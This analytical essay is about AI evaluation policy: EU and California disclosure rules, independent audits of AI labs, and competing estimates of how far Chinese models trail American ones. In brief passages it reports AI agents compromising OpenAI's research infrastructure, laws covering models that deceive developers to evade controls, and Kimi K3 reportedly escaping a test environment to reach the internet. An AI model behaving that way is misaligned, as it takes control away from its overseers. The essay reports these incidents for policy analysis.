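A company that sells one of the most capable models in the EU must explain the model's risks to the AI Office and cannot lawfully refuse because the test results are embarrassing. The UN scientific panel's statement that government experts mainly see the test results companies choose to share is therefore now too strong for the EU. In California, such a company must at least publish a safety framework and follow it.

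The claim is much more accurate for the public. Officials in both places must generally keep what they receive confidential, and companies can leave sensitive details out of what they publish. Neither set of rules required Anthropic to publish its 26% figure or OpenAI to publish its 46% figure, or required the companies to use methods that would make the two comparable. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

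The law is also weakest before release, when the companies have their strongest models to themselves. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so an official who waited for the report on a finished model would have learned of the incident late. SB 53 covers internal use, but the company writes the summaries itself. The company has to report a model that deceives its developer to evade controls only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it makes that judgement first.

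OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to track publicly how far AI is automating AI research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). OpenAI already publishes such figures, so it has something to gain from a law that makes its rivals do the same, but this doesn't make the argument wrong. Voluntary disclosure puts the most open company at a disadvantage, since critics can quote its figures but have none from its rivals.

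### Secrecy and security

Someone who fears a race between AI companies has reason to accept Anthropic's explanation for its redactions, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace might help others do the same. But the most convincing evidence of a speed-up often shows how it happened. If the company alone decides what is too useful to publish, it can remove, even unintentionally, the evidence outsiders would need to challenge its conclusions.

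Security is a stronger reason for limiting access to the models themselves. Attackers could bribe or hack anyone who can use an unreleased model with its safeguards lowered, so each additional person with access adds risk. Testers can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and systems, where they don't need copies of the weights.

Neither objection justifies withholding details that would make the companies' figures easier to interpret and would tell competitors very little. Anthropic could publish how often people agree with Claude's automation levels. OpenAI could publish how many uncertain cases it left out and what the 46% would become if those cases all counted as failures.

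Where the evidence really is sensitive, a second outside team could examine it separately and publish only its own estimate. If the two teams reached 1.9 and 1.8 from the same hidden data, their estimates would be more convincing than METR's alone. If they reached 1.9 and 1.2, readers would know that people can draw very different conclusions from the data.

### Making outside checks routine

Anthropic could make this possible with its plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the 26%. The plan would be more persuasive if the evaluators could publish without Anthropic's approval and the company could not remove them for an unwelcome finding.

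In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's SB 53 requires them only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

A familiar weakness of financial audits is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. METR refuses payment from the AI companies whose models it tests, but it still depends on them for access and free use of those models. A regulator could instead choose the auditors and charge the companies a fee. The auditors would also need an agreed standard, and the guidance from the governments' testing network does not yet cover AI agents.

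Finding qualified, independent people to do these checks would probably be harder than paying them. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks, so doing the same at four companies twice a year would occupy about five people full time. They would need to understand frontier research well enough to question it and have no stake in the companies, many of which would like to hire them.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute called AVERI to promote such audits. In January 2026 it proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allow. At the highest, auditors would have enough access to rule out deception by the company, so their findings could support a treaty between rival governments.

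## Can the United States and China agree on how their models compare?

On most broad measures, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and the size of the gap matters to both governments. If the lead is long, American officials have time to prepare for a dangerous ability before anyone can download a model that has it. A short lead suggests that export controls on chips haven't held Chinese companies back much. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to eight months, mostly because people measured different things.

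### One model, three delays

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337, a level that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, first reached on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December no other open-weight model had passed Kimi, and the delay had grown to 93 days. The delay is 52 days if measured to 23 October, when Moonshot released Kimi without its weights.

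All three figures are correct. The shorter two are the time Moonshot took to catch up, and the longest is the time since any model first reached the ability of today's best open-weight model. The longest figure grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so a commentator can make the gap look larger or smaller by choosing when to measure it.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as catching up, because the top score jumps when a company releases a better model. Suppose American companies release a model that scores 300 in January and one that scores 320 in July, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 310 in August. The Chinese model is one month behind if analysts count from July, when the Americans first had a model at least that good. It is seven months behind if they count from January, when the last leading American model it beats came out.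 It is four months behind if they draw a straight line between the two American scores, which passes 310 in April. The blogger scaling01 sets out these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitted lines. Raschka uses the first rule, which tends to give the shortest delays.

Epoch AI tried two rules for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up, using the same data for January to May 2026. The best open-weight models were four months behind on average if a model needs only a 5% chance of being better, and six months behind if its estimated score has to be higher.

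Differences in score also change quickly. In late October, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis measure. Kimi ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Anthropic and OpenAI then released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by early December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

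Such swings make trends in the gap hard to extend. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a line through the shrinking delays on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted the forecast because the average delay across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months over the same period. The doubt was justified, as Raschka's figure for 3 December was 93 days.

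Percentage leads can mislead even more when they are calculated from a rating whose zero is arbitrary. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on LMArena, the public-vote leaderboard, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The 1.7% lead was about 23 rating points, which means people preferred the American model's answers roughly 53% of the time.

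### Different tests, different gaps

The choice of tests makes the biggest difference to the estimated gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used the Intelligence Index and found DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the closed frontier and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind. But CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a gap of about six months for GLM-5.2. The two methods therefore rank the two models in opposite order by how close each came to the frontier of its time.

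Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also estimates the gap, using METR's data on task lengths. Mozilla supports open-source software, so it has some interest in reporting a small gap, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

| Source and period | What it compares | Method | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
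| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Nine benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
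| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

Three of the rows compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. But these rows leave out the comparison among open-weight models, where China leads. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, scores 323 on Raschka's index, 14 points below the Chinese model Kimi. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers would therefore find that the highest-scoring option is Chinese.

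All of these estimates could also change if they included internal models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives some idea of how much, because it includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%, so including the restricted model nearly doubles the gap. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't tell whether those are closer to their American counterparts.

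### What CAISI found

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in 2025, found the company's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is more useful for studying the gap, because its results vary so much between benchmarks. The table gives results for six of the nine benchmarks.

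| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | Yes | 32%, estimated from part of the test | 46% | 71% |
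| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek's technical report, which used benchmarks the company selected, made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

One explanation is that Chinese companies tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Epoch warns that it may have underestimated the gap for this reason. But DeepSeek also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Saturation probably explains part of the pattern, since a model can't be far behind on a maths test where every model scores above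 90%.

CAISI combines the scores using a version of item response theory, the method behind Epoch's index, and gives each field equal weight. V4 Pro scores 800 points and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The same gap can therefore be fairly described as eight months or as half the success rate on hard tasks.

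Z.ai and CAISI disagreed in a similar way about GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, which Z.ai could not have prepared for, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

In July, two articles published four days apart gave very different pictures of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with American models. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, then reported the results of a joint British and American test by UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American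 models completed 28.5. Both articles could be right, because a model can be close to the frontier in general and far from it in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI also stressed that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was unusually uncertain because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### Cheaper than what?

Chinese models do better on price, which matters more to some buyers than small differences in ability. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered similar in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above. The range is wide partly because DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input text but less for output, so which model is cheaper depends on the task.

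This price comparison depends on the earlier judgment of which model V4 Pro matches. Anyone who believes DeepSeek's own results would compare it with Opus 4.6, which costs far more per token, and find a much larger saving. Mozilla's report also shows that the saving depends on the model chosen for comparison. In September, the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points at 60% of the price, but it trailed Claude Fable 5 by two points at 30% of the price.

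### A judge with a stake in the result

A Chinese reader has good reasons to be suspicious of CAISI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China. The Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told it to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Some Americans also want to use its findings against Chinese companies. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes using test results to justify restrictions on Chinese models and calls for the United States to "go on offense" against their developers.

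CAISI's methods are nonetheless fairly generous to the models it tests, so it probably isn't trying to make Chinese models look bad. It chose its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results, used the developers' recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing some of their published scores. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own instructions on the maths tests; scores were 5–10% lower without them. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart, after finding DeepSeek's earlier models behind on cost.

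The best answer to the suspicion is that others can check CAISI's results. A laboratory in Beijing can download V4 Pro and run it on seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks. If CAISI had lowered the model's scores, by mistake or on purpose, the laboratory would get higher ones and could publish them.

However, it could not repeat the whole comparison, so open weights alone would not let it verify how far the Chinese model is behind. The two benchmarks that aren't public are among those with the widest gaps. The American models' scores are also harder to reproduce because those models are closed. For the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. A Chinese tester using the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 might see it refuse many of the hacking tasks, and conclude that the gap was smaller than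 CAISI had reported.

Outsiders also can't see which results the government holds back. According to the first-hand account in Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while officials hesitated. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments. CAISI had lost two directors since April, the first after four days. An institution this exposed to politics could give a slanted picture by choosing which reports to release, even if every report it published were accurate.

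Testing with allies helps a little. Just Security argues that regular joint assessments would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as protectionism. But Britain is a close American ally, so Chinese officials may see its findings as no more independent than CAISI's. Singapore might be more convincing, since it ran many of the testing network's joint exercises and has close ties with both the United States and China.

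### How Chinese testers and commentators see it

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, set up in 2025, links existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a set of leaderboards that covers Chinese and foreign models. In July 2025 it published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested models from both countries for dangerous abilities, including hacking and help with biological weapons. None of them crossed the report's "red lines". The report is the nearest Chinese equivalent to CAISI's work, but it assesses whether models are too dangerous, not which country is ahead. The models it covers are also now old.

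Chinese commentary on the gap is surprisingly close to American estimates. 佘 writes that Kimi K3 cut the gap from more than a year to about four months, which matches Epoch's average for open-weight models in early 2026. For K3.1 Pro, the article cites familiar evidence, including the Artificial Analysis index and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark on which K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4.

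The angrier dispute is about how Chinese companies caught up. American officials and companies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. According to Just Security, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot credits its own innovations in the model's design. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro refutes the accusation because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. This isn't conclusive. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it would have kept anything K3 learned by distillation. No benchmark can settle the question, because benchmarks measure how well a model performs, not how it acquired its skills.

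Fudan University's commentary on the UN panel suggests that some Chinese scholars would welcome shared testing. It calls for more independent tests and for developing countries to help build assessments rather than only be assessed. The same argument applies to China, whose government has little reason to accept a measurement that Americans designed, ran and chose to publish.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

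The two governments spent more of the summer at separate events than in joint work. The UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva in early July, and China held its World AI Conference in Shanghai later that month. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue on 23 July, described the summits as a sign that the two countries were moving apart.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. The governments also agreed to speed up work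 on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Neither text's AI passage mentions sharing test results or forming a common view of what models can do.

The main difference between the two texts is that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI". Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so an official who knows only the American text could misunderstand what the dialogue covers. The leaders' attitudes differed more than the texts did. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that it must develop under human control.

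Governments could still share some information about capability through the incident channel. According to Khanna's letter, researchers reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. To warn another government about such an episode, officials would have to describe what the model did and under what conditions. But these warnings would cover single events after something had gone wrong, so they could not replace regular tests.

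Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of an agreement that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. None of these accounts mentions test results, and the differences between them suggest that the two countries are some way from agreeing on a joint table of scores.

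The UN's scientific panel has two members each from the United States and China, which might help the two countries form a common view, but the United States voted against the panel's membership.

### What each side would gain or lose

American officials would mainly gain better warning. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI found that open-weight models were catching up in cybersecurity and that defenders had only "a short window to prepare". With an agreed estimate of the delay, officials would know roughly how long that window is. They would lose some control over the message and might have to reveal private tests. If CAISI shared PortBench with Chinese testers, Chinese companies could train on it, and its results would no longer measure what they do now.

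China would gain a say in how others judge its models, and credit for results that Americans now attribute to copying. It would also find unwelcome results harder to reject. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 did not refuse to help build an attack in any of ten tasks. Beijing could not easily dismiss that finding as propaganda if a Chinese institute had co-signed it.

China might reasonably fear that Washington would use any agreed estimate of the gap between the two countries' models against it. A small gap would strengthen the case for tighter chip controls, and a large one would suggest that the existing controls work and should stay. This fear is probably a bigger obstacle to agreement than any dispute about statistics.

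The two countries could start with models that both can already download. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each test Amazon Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, using new tasks that each side wrote and shared only when testing began. Neither government would have to give access to a closed model or reveal its existing secret tests. The exercise would cover only open-weight models, where China leads, and not the closed models in which the United States is ahead. But if the institutes got different scores from identical weights, they could compare records and find out why, as the British, American and Singaporean institutes did with Llama.
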